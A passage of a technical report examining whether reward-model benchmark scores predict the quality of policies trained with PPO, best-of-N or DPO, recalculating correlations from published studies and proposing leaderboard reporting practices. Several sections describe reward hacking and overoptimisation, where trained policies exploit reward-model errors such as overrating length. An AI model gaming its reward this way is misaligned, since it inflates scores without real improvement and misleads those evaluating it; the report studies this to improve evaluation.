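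Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is closely related to the policy, since it and Tulu were both trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The reward models built on it were also the best of the 17 at choosing among the policy's own responses. They could evidently judge the policy's responses at the start, so the problem must arise during training.

The preference data had a smaller effect. A Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data led to a policy score of 58.5, and adding the Tulu data raised it to 60.4.

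Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the mismatched models with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained, so an unlucky penalty setting is a less likely explanation. But the evidence for the lineage effect comes from only three reward models and one starting policy. All 17 reward models use the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO. The experiment therefore includes no reward models from other families such as Qwen or Gemma.

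The PPE results don't show the same effect for DPO. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes from the same Llama 3.1 8B line as PPE's policy, and training with it brought no improvement. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from an unrelated family and trained the third-best policy.

### One table, three different correlations

The 17 PPO runs can support almost any answer on whether ranking higher on RewardBench 2 predicts a better policy, depending on which reward models are included. Malik and colleagues don't report the correlations below, which were calculated for this report from their results for each reward model, with confidence intervals from Fisher's formula.

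| Reward models included | Number | Correlation between benchmark score and PPO result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| All but the worst one | 16 | +0.21 | −0.32 to 0.64 |
| All but the three with reversed preferences | 14 | −0.72 | −0.90 to −0.31 |
| Only the nine matched, ordinary ones | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |

The high correlation in the first row depends on a single reward model. To compute a correlation, one multiplies each model's distance from the average benchmark score by its policy's distance from the average policy score, and adds up the products. The worst reward model is 50.5 points below average on the benchmark and its policy is 19.1 points below average, so it contributes 966 of the total of 1,119 for all 17 models. A point this far from the others has high leverage, which means it can determine the slope almost alone. Fisher's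 interval assumes that no point is this extreme, so the correlation is much less certain than its interval suggests.

The bad reward models are valid data points, and including them shows that the benchmark can detect a broken reward model. But people don't use leaderboards to avoid reward models trained on reversed preferences, and the +0.72 is almost no help in choosing between two good ones.

The −0.72 correlation, by contrast, is confounded by whether the reward model matches the policy. The five mismatched reward models average 69.3 on the benchmark and their policies average 56.4. The nine matched ones average 60.6 and their policies 60.1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Skywork data both raise benchmark scores, and in this experiment both happened to be mismatched with the policy. The negative correlation mostly reflects the difference between these two groups, so it doesn't show that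 a higher score makes a reward model worse.

Using −0.72 as an estimate for other projects would also be wrong. If Malik and colleagues had trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead, the three Llama-based reward models would have been the matched ones, and the correlation might well have been positive. The size of the correlation depends, too, on how many mismatched reward models the team included.

The last row, which removes both problems, shows little evidence of a correlation. Its interval runs from strongly negative to moderately positive, and the policies differ by about as much as two runs of the same recipe. The simplest reading is that PPO results level off once a matched reward model scores above some threshold. On this evidence, the threshold is somewhere between 42 and 50 points, well below the score of every model on the published list of leaders. A larger experiment with harder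 tests might still find differences above it.

### Tests with culture, safety and personal taste

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, report the strongest link between benchmark scores and policy quality for reinforcement learning. Their benchmark, CARB, tests whether reward models pick the culturally appropriate answer out of four, across ten cultures and ten languages. They trained 17 policies from the same Tulu model that Ai2 used, with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variance in the policies' results, a correlation of at least 0.77. M-RewardBench, a machine translation of the first RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

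With 17 reward models, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.46 to 0.91, so some relationship is very likely. The policies were evaluated on three tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour, and on two of them GPT-4o graded the answers partly for cultural relevance. CARB may therefore be a good guide to culturally aware policies without being a better guide to policies in general. Zhang and colleagues chose the reward models to vary in base model and benchmark score, and fitted one line through all 17. A few very weak reward models could be enough to produce a high r², as they are in Ai2's data, so the r² doesn't show how well CARB separates the good ones.

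Zhou and colleagues tested RMB only with best-of-N selection because they considered reinforcement learning too slow and unstable. Reward models picked one of five responses to prompts from general tests and from AdvBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the quality of the picked responses, more strongly for its best-of-N part than for its pairwise part, while RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly.

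The test covered only reward models that output a number, so it left out the generative models that hold four of the top five places on RMB's leaderboard. Zhou and colleagues also matched the generators to the difficulty of each test, and avoided mixing responses from several large models because the reward models tended to favour one model's responses. A user whose candidates come from several strong models would face this bias.

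Success at best-of-N doesn't carry over to PPO either. Among the 14 reward models in Ai2's data that were trained on correctly labelled preferences, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results is −0.54. This correlation is confounded in the same way as the −0.72, but it shows that a benchmark tested only against best-of-N results needs a separate test against PPO results.

The smallest of these studies is *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. Each of six reward models was used to train a policy with PPO, starting from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant, and a random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in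 four. The paper nevertheless calls its benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

| Reward model | Average accuracy (%) | Score of its PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.329 |

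The reward model ranked first on the benchmark also trained the best policy. But the reward model ranked last, which did barely better than chance, trained the second-best policy, almost level with the best. Two of the policies scored below the untrained model's 0.136. The training had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the results look unstable. The policy trained with the 8B Skywork model scored 0.361 in one domain and 0.022 in another.

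The paper also reports a score of 0.93 out of 1 on a ranking measure called NDCG, but NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the list. With six models and the paper's formula, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

### Why new benchmarks win their own tests

PPE and RMB predicted results better than RewardBench in their developers' own tests. CARB beat M-RewardBench, and *Personalized RewardBench* beat two earlier personalised test sets. It is unlikely that every new benchmark really is the best predictor, and there are more ordinary explanations for these results.

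The benchmark and the outcome often come from the same source. PPE tests how well reward models predict the votes of Chatbot Arena users, and then Chatbot Arena users judge the policies. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the policies answer the benchmark's own questions, and a language model grades them against the same lists of user wishes that defined the benchmark's right answers. This is legitimate when the outcome is what the user cares about, but it gives the new benchmark an advantage over a general one, and the result may not hold for other outcomes.

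Researchers also have to choose the policy, the generator, the tests, the correlation measure and the reward models. Several of the choices above, such as dropping generators that give little signal, have good reasons. But with each choice, researchers may keep the setup that favors their new benchmark, even without intending to. They are also less likely to publish the comparison, or the benchmark itself, if the benchmark predicts nothing. Most comparisons use between six and 20 reward models, so a correlation 0.2 or 0.3 higher than a rival benchmark's is often within the range of chance.

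Older benchmarks also become less useful because, by the time a successor appears, developers have been selecting reward models by the old scores for a year or more. The leading models therefore have similar scores, which do little to predict which one will train the better policy.

A better test compares benchmarks from several teams against outcomes from a single team. Malik and colleagues published the data for this, giving each reward model's scores on five benchmarks along with its best-of-16 and PPO results. The correlations below are again new calculations from their data, for the 14 reward models without reversed preferences.

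| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

In Ai2's best-of-16 results, both halves of PPE and RM-Bench did better than RewardBench 2. The differences are uncertain because only 14 models were tested: the interval for a correlation of 0.66 runs from 0.20 to 0.88, and for 0.88 it runs from 0.66 to 0.96. But these results don't suggest that RewardBench 2 is the best of the five benchmarks for selection, even though its own developers chose the generator and tests.

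All five correlations with PPO are negative, including those for PPE, whose scores had predicted DPO results in its developers' own experiment. The same five mismatched reward models cause the negative correlation each time. Malik and colleagues also conclude that the problem isn't specific to their benchmark. On four of the five benchmarks, a developer who chose the top-ranked reward model for this PPO run would have picked one of the three Llama-based models. On the fifth, PPE's human votes, a Llama-based model ties for first place with one of the matched Tulu-based models.

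## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the 2025 results on RewardBench 2, but it worked poorly for training four small language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of the four with 13 reward models and measured how much its responses improved. The Skywork model came 12th, 11th, 12th and 10th. InternLM2's 1.8B reward model produced the best policy from the OLMo model but the worst from each of the other three. One of those three, a 1B Llama model, won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting version after training, although the reward model's accuracy on the training prompts was slightly above the median of the 13.

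Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could cause a more accurate reward model to train a worse policy. More than one can act at once, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Accuracy on other models' responses

Benchmarks measure accuracy mostly on other models' responses, while in PPO the reward model scores only on-policy responses, those that the current policy writes.

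Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much this matters. They trained five reward models for one policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. The table also includes ArmoRM and a version of it that ranks responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. The last column shows how far apart each reward model's scores are.

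| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6 | 73.2 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 75.8 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6 | 75.4 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7 | 76.2 | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 100 | 100 | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 100 | 100 | 0.256 |

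The five trained reward models rank in almost exactly the opposite order when tested on other models' responses instead of the policy's own. The reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's responses trained worse policies. They also tended to cause reward hacking, where a policy earns higher scores without getting better.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on responses from the model to be trained, Llama 3 8B, and found little benefit. For PPO, accuracy on that model's own responses had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other models and 0.61 for the original RewardBench responses. For best-of-N, the model's own responses gave a correlation of 0.64, the lowest of the five. These responses may have helped so little because they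 were generated before training, and PPO changes how the policy responds.

The choice of test prompts also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results fell steadily. Even when both were measured on math prompts, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results, compared with 0.61 for best-of-N results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

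### Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps

Training depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, because PPO and related methods strengthen a response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Razin and colleagues measure the gaps with reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is the average squared distance of a response's score from the policy's average score:

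Var = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)])²]

Here y and y′ are responses drawn from the policy. The variance also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn responses, so it is low when the reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy can give four responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Probability | Score from A | Score from B |
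|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 45% | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 45% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Reward model A orders all six pairs correctly. B gets one wrong, because it prefers the poor response to the middling one. A's reward variance is about 0.00004 and B's is 0.083, roughly 2,000 times as large. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes the logit at a rate of

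π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

For the good response, this is 0.10 × (0.52 − 0.5065) = 0.00135 with A and 0.10 × (1 − 0.145) = 0.0855 with B. B, the less accurate reward model, therefore promotes the good response 63 times as fast at the start. A's scores cover a wide range, but most of that range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy almost never writes gibberish.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

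(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts at the start of training. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. When the variance is low, the gradient (the direction and strength of the update) is close to zero and changes slowly, so training can't speed up quickly.

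The theorem assumes very small steps and exact gradients. It also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, or progress in the right direction. In an experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in the reward being optimized. But that model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much.

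Two further theorems cover policies with a separate logit for each response. One shows that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains the policy arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one trains it fast. The theorem doesn't show how common such reward models are. The other shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy. For example, if a reward model gives a high score to a single response and the same low score to everything else, a policy that sometimes writes that response learns quickly, while one that almost never writes it barely learns.

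When Razin and colleagues trained the Pythia policy with each reward model in their table, the version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

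After one pass, reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and accuracy on UltraFeedback had one of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These values are consistent with a sample of only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The negative correlation for accuracy therefore partly reflects that design, and Razin and colleagues say it need not hold for other sets of reward models. The slow training with a perfectly accurate reward model is stronger evidence, because that model differs from the true reward only in the size of the gaps between its scores.

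The effect of small reward gaps also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should undo much of the effect, though it also magnifies noise when the responses are nearly equal. The size of the gaps doesn't matter in best-of-N, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. This may help explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

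Reward variance might also explain why Ai2's Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the Tulu policy's responses but poor at training that policy. They may have ranked the responses well but given them scores that were close together. Checking this would require measuring the variance of their scores on that policy's responses.

### Training exploits the reward model's errors

Training moves a policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

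The simplest model of the problem treats the reward model's score as true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality has variance σ_q² and the noise has variance σ², then responses chosen for their high scores are better on average, but only a fraction f of the gain in score is real:

f = σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ²)

The same two variances determine the reward model's accuracy on random pairs of responses. Wen and colleagues solve this relation numerically, but it simplifies to

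accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π

where π is the usual constant, 3.14. With 65% accuracy, about a fifth of the gain in score is real. With 75% it is half, and with 90% it is nine tenths.

Under this model, accuracy would predict policy quality perfectly, and quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors are larger for some kinds of response than for others. For example, a reward model that overrates length may do well on test responses of ordinary length, but a policy can learn to write far longer ones. Accuracy on existing responses is weak evidence about the errors that such a policy will find.

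Wen and colleagues tested this in a setting where the true reward is known. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B chat model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each reward model to build a policy from that chat model, once with best-of-N and once with PPO. The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes overoptimisation easier.

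Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the true standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. For every pair, Wen and colleagues compared the imperfect reward model's accuracy on 2,733 RewardBench prompts with the share of the possible improvement that its policy achieved:

(J(trained policy) − J(starting policy))/(J(ideal policy) − J(starting policy))

J is the average score according to the true standard, and the ideal policy is the one trained directly on that standard.

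Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and note that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. When some reward models served as the true standard, quality hardly fell no matter how strong the selection was, but with others it fell for nearly every imperfect reward model.

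The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 separate experiments. All ten share a base model with the policy and differ only in their label noise. Public reward models differ in many more ways, so their accuracy may well be a weaker predictor of policy quality.

Accuracy predicted best-of-N results better when the test compared mid-ranked responses with poor ones, and PPO results better when it compared top responses with mid-ranked ones. PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-N does, so it matters more whether the reward model can tell good responses from very good ones.

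Measuring accuracy on more responses per prompt also raised its correlation with PPO results slightly, from 0.64 with two responses to 0.67 with five. The extra responses need labels, however. When Wen and colleagues held the labelling budget fixed, more responses per prompt helped for best-of-N but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar gap in creative writing. The researchers trained generative judges of five sizes to imitate a larger reference judge. Each judge then trained policies with an online form of DPO, repeatedly comparing new pairs of stories from the current policy. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons,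 according to the reference judge.

Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at an intermediate stage to 82.3% later, but the earlier version trained the better policy. A policy trained with a reasoning judge also showed overoptimisation, with its rating reaching 803 and then falling to 501. At the same point in training, a policy guided by an untrained version of that judge had reached 542.

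These results depend heavily on the reference judge, which also answers immediately and may favour policies trained by similar judges. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from a policy trained by an immediate-answer judge in 42, close to an even split. In one of the winning policies, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, so that policy may have exploited the reference judge too. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself causes the problem.

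### Some errors help the policy

Accuracy treats all wrong orderings alike. Shang and colleagues argue that an error's effect depends on which response the reward model misjudges and how often the policy writes it. They use the rule from the example above, in which a response's logit changes in proportion to its probability and to how far its score exceeds the average. From this they derive three kinds of error:

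- **Harmful:** a bad response gets a high score, which can cause reward hacking. A middling score can also do harm if the policy writes the bad response often, because training may get stuck on it.
- **Benign:** the misjudged response is very rare, or its score is below the policy's average anyway. Training then does little to promote it.
- **Beneficial:** a mediocre response that the policy often writes gets too low a score, which leaves room for a better one.

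One simulation shows how an error can help. A policy gives the best response (true reward 1) 5% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 50% of the time, and three bad ones (−1 each) 15% of the time each, so the average reward is 0. At the start, training raises the logit of the best response at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and that of the mediocre one at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast, and the policy settles on that response for a long time.

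Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, the best response gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and every other response is pushed down. The policy moves straight to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen language model to obey two constraints at once, giving half credit for obeying one. When one constraint was much easier, the policy could end up learning only that one. When it got credit only for obeying both, it sometimes learned both, but in about half of those runs it learned neither.

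Harm-aware accuracy applies the idea to reward model evaluation. An item counts as correct if

highest score among the worse responses < max(score of the best response, policy's average score)

The policy's average reward comes from ten responses sampled for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 2.1 to the correct response and 2.3 to the highest-scoring wrong one. The model fails the ordinary test because the wrong response scores higher. If the policy's responses average 2.5, the model still passes the harm-aware test, because the wrong response scores below that average and training would discourage it.

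The table below shows rank correlations between each kind of accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward. The correlations in each row are calculated from Shang and colleagues' published results for 13 reward models. Unless otherwise noted, ArmoRM provides the true reward and the training prompts come from UltraFeedback.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 prompts |
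|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompts from WildChat | −0.26 | −0.15 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Skywork as true reward | 0.76 | 0.89 | – |

Harm-aware accuracy has at least as high a rank correlation as ordinary accuracy in every row, but in the first five rows its correlation never exceeds 0.40. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. The two measures are almost identical for Qwen, probably because an untuned base model writes such weak responses that few wrong responses score below its average.

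The last row shows that the source of the true reward can matter more than the choice of metric. When Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B replaced ArmoRM as the true reward, ordinary accuracy became a good predictor of policy quality. Five of the 13 reward models in that test come from the same Skywork series, and they trained the five policies that the new true reward scored highest. Similarity between those reward models and the true reward may therefore explain much of the high correlation.

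On RewardBench 2 prompts, the more accurate reward models tended to improve the OLMo policy less, with a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and improvement. The correlation is almost the same when GPT-4 rates the policies instead of ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy on the same prompts also correlates negatively with improvement for OLMo and both Llama policies. However, these were short runs on small models, with two passes through the prompts, so they mainly show which reward models produce early gains.

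### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A generative reward model can pick the better response for a bad reason, such as the response's use of bullet points. If that reason influences its verdicts during training, the policy may learn to write bullet points instead of better answers. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

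Lai and colleagues then checked the judges' explanations. Gemini 3 Pro prepared a reference explanation for each item, based on human comments where the dataset had them, and decided whether the judge had identified the same decisive difference. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 59% came with a wrong or irrelevant reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The fidelity score counts only items where both the verdict and the reason are right:

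fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with bad reasons)

For RRM-32B, this is 74.7% × 0.41, or 30.6%. For Qwen3-14B, it is 44.5%.

On HelpSteer3, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for the fidelity score. The paper doesn't state how many judges these figures cover, but its description and results suggest seven: RRM-32B and six judges based on Qwen3 models, all used to train the same 8B policy. With seven judges, the 95% interval for the correlation is −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for the fidelity score.

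Most of the contrast between the two metrics comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published results give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. RRM-32B is a fair test case because a useful metric should detect a judge that ruins a policy, but its failure led Lai and colleagues to develop the fidelity score, so it can't count as independent confirmation. The fidelity score still does better than accuracy without RRM-32B on the two other benchmarks they used, by 0.81 to 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and by 0.92 to 0.65 on PPE's human votes, but those figures come from the same six policies.

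The training comparison is more persuasive. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges of two sizes, rewarding some for any correct verdict and others only when the verdict was correct and the reasons were sound. The judges that also needed sound reasons produced better policies at both sizes, scoring 59.7 against 57.6 with the 8B judges and 61.7 against 59.4 with the 14B judges. Each result seems to come from a single run.

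In one comparison, the judge with the lower fidelity score produced a slightly better policy. Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it scored 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the untrained judge. That 0.3 difference may well be chance, but so might some of the other small differences behind the correlations.

Flawed reasoning could also explain why Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges trained worse policies, since the judges were rewarded for their verdicts and their reasoning was never checked. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

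### Have other teams tested these metrics?

No one seems to have independently tested any of the new metrics as a way to rank reward models for training. Razin and colleagues tested reward variance with different policies, true rewards and algorithms, but they ran all the experiments themselves. *MMR1* (2025), a project on models that reason about images and text, proves a related theorem and uses reward variance to choose training prompts. This supports the idea that variance speeds up learning, but it doesn't show that variance can identify the better of two reward models.

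Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy on two sets of training prompts, with two true rewards and with GPT judges. Most new metrics are tested less widely, but four of the five researchers also worked on the reward variance study, and no policy had more than 3 billion parameters. Lai and colleagues tested the fidelity score on three benchmarks, but always against policies trained from one starting model. The score also applies only to judges that write explanations, so it can't be used on conventional reward models.

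More than one team has tested two simpler changes to the test data. The first, measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses, looked important in Razin and colleagues' experiments but made little difference in Wen and colleagues'. The second, using more responses per prompt, has better support for best-of-N, because both Wen and colleagues' results and Zhou and colleagues' results for RMB support it. For PPO, the evidence comes from Wen and colleagues alone, and the gain disappears when labels are limited.

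Even if independent tests support reward variance and harm-aware accuracy, these metrics can't give a single ranking of reward models that holds for every policy. Both depend on the policy's own responses, so their values for the same reward model differ from policy to policy.

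## What should leaderboards, model developers and users report?

Leaderboard operators could make ranks much more informative without collecting new data. Testing a reward model on a benchmark produces a result for every prompt, and those results are enough to calculate error bars, paired comparisons and rank intervals. Other improvements require developers to disclose what they tried, or someone to pay for new prompts and training runs.

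### What leaderboards publish now

The RewardBench 2 leaderboard on Hugging Face lets users download final and domain scores, but not results for individual prompts. A Stanford University database has item-level results for 188 models on 1,824 items from the benchmark. The full benchmark has 1,865 prompts, so anyone using the database should first check which are missing. For the models it covers, an outsider could run the paired tests and replace the assumed correlation of 0.5 with a measured one.

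The public table doesn't list every model that Ai2 has tested. The leaderboard's code removes internal runs, and the change history of Ai2's *reward-bench* includes the entry "hide preview models from leaderboard". Ai2 may have good reasons for both, but readers can't tell how many models the listed ones were chosen from.

Some language model leaderboards already report uncertainty, as Chatbot Arena does with its rank ranges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives 95% intervals and counts how many models are statistically indistinguishable from the leader, meaning that they score above the lower end of the leader's interval. On RewardBench 2 this rule would put two models in the top group, because the leader's interval starts at 82.0 and the second model scored 82.1. A paired comparison would be a better test of whether two models differ.

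Official guidance is recent. Early in 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The most detailed advice is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. It is written for outside evaluators of language models, but most of the advice also suits reward models.

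### A reporting checklist

In the last column, "established" means that a leaderboard, a research team or an official guide already follows or recommends the practice.

| Who | What to report or do | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Results for every prompt | Readers can't run paired comparisons | Established, but not on the leaderboard itself |
| Operators | Intervals for scores and ranks, and tiers | Sampling error | Established (*MÖVE*, Chatbot Arena) |
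| Operators | Domain weights, and the rank under a second weighting | The order depends on the weights | Second rank proposed here |
| Operators | All submissions, including withdrawn ones | Hidden selection | Singh and colleagues recommend it for Chatbot Arena |
| Operators | A hidden test set, replaced on a schedule | Test reuse and contamination | Hidden sets established, schedule proposed here |
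| Operators | Rounded scores and few submissions on the hidden set | Feedback reveals the test | Rounding established in theory, submission limit proposed here |
| Developers | Checkpoints, seeds and prompts tried, and the data used to choose among them | Selection of lucky results | Established (International Network) |
| Developers | Scores from at least three training runs | Variation between runs | Proposed here |
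| Developers | Contamination checks, with the score on unmatched prompts | Leaked test data | Checks established, second score proposed here |
| Anyone claiming better policies | Metric, reward models and policy, all fixed in advance | Choice of a favourable result | Established as preregistration |
| Anyone claiming better policies | Number of reward models and an interval for the correlation | Small samples | Standard statistics |
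| Anyone claiming better policies | The correlation without extreme models, and within one lineage | A few models decide the result | Proposed here |
| Anyone claiming better policies | Several training runs per reward model | Noise in the policies' scores | Proposed here |

Operators should publish the score of every response, not just whether the model got each prompt right. That is about 7,000 numbers per model, excluding Ties. Other researchers could then measure the gaps between scores, recalculate the ranking without disputed labels, or fit models like those of Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). These models estimate each item's difficulty and the uncertainty of the scores. Rank intervals on a public leaderboard should be simultaneous.

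### Hidden and renewed test sets

RewardBench 2's labels are public, so a hidden test would need new prompts. The leaderboard operator could leave the current set open for development and build a second one by the same procedure for official ranks. The operator would run each submitted model itself, publish scores rounded to whole points and allow, say, four submissions per developer per year. If a developer's candidates are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of four inflates the score by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the best of 100. On a test of 2,000 prompts, limiting submissions reduces this inflation more than an algorithm such as the Ladder, whose guarantee is weak at that size.

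NIST, a US government agency, has started testing AI models on data they have not been exposed to, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program begins with vision language models, so it doesn't yet help anyone choosing a reward model.

Hiding a test set makes its label errors harder to find. Land and Bikel could flag a fifth of the instruction-following labels in RewardBench 2 only because the labels were public. The operator could publish a random tenth of the hidden set and let outside auditors examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement. A tenth is enough for a rough check. If 10% of the labels in a sample of 186 prompts were wrong, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 6% and 15%. After a year, the operator would replace the hidden set and release all of the old one, along with every model's per-prompt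 results.

Two other risks are harder to remove. Ai2 trains reward models and ranks them, so its staff would know the hidden prompts. The leaderboard should mark Ai2's own entries to show this. Testing a commercial model through its provider's servers reveals the prompts to that provider, though not the labels. The leaderboard could test those models last, shortly before it retires the set.

The usual objection to replacing a test is that old and new scores are no longer comparable. The operator can link the two versions by running the same k reference models on both, then comparing each model with the reference models' average on its own version. Suppose the versions are the same size and every pair of models has the same correlation. The variance of a comparison between an old model and a new one is then

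(1 + 1/k) × the variance of a direct paired comparison on one version

With ten reference models, the standard error grows by only 5%. But this works only if the new prompts are of the same kind as the old ones. If the reference models had trained on the old test, their lower scores on the new one would look like extra difficulty, and every new model would seem better than it is. When old models' weights are still available, it is safer to rerun those models on the new version.

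### An example entry

This is how Ai2's 8B reward model could appear under these rules. The scores come from Malik and colleagues, and the ranks are among the 21 leading models in their 2025 results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, by Ai2 (which also runs the leaderboard) |
| Test | RewardBench 2, public version, 1,865 prompts |
| Final score | 72.8 (95% interval 70.5–75.2), six domains weighted equally |
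| Rank | 20th of 21 (simultaneous 95% interval 8–21), tier 3 |
| Rank with every prompt weighted equally | 21st |
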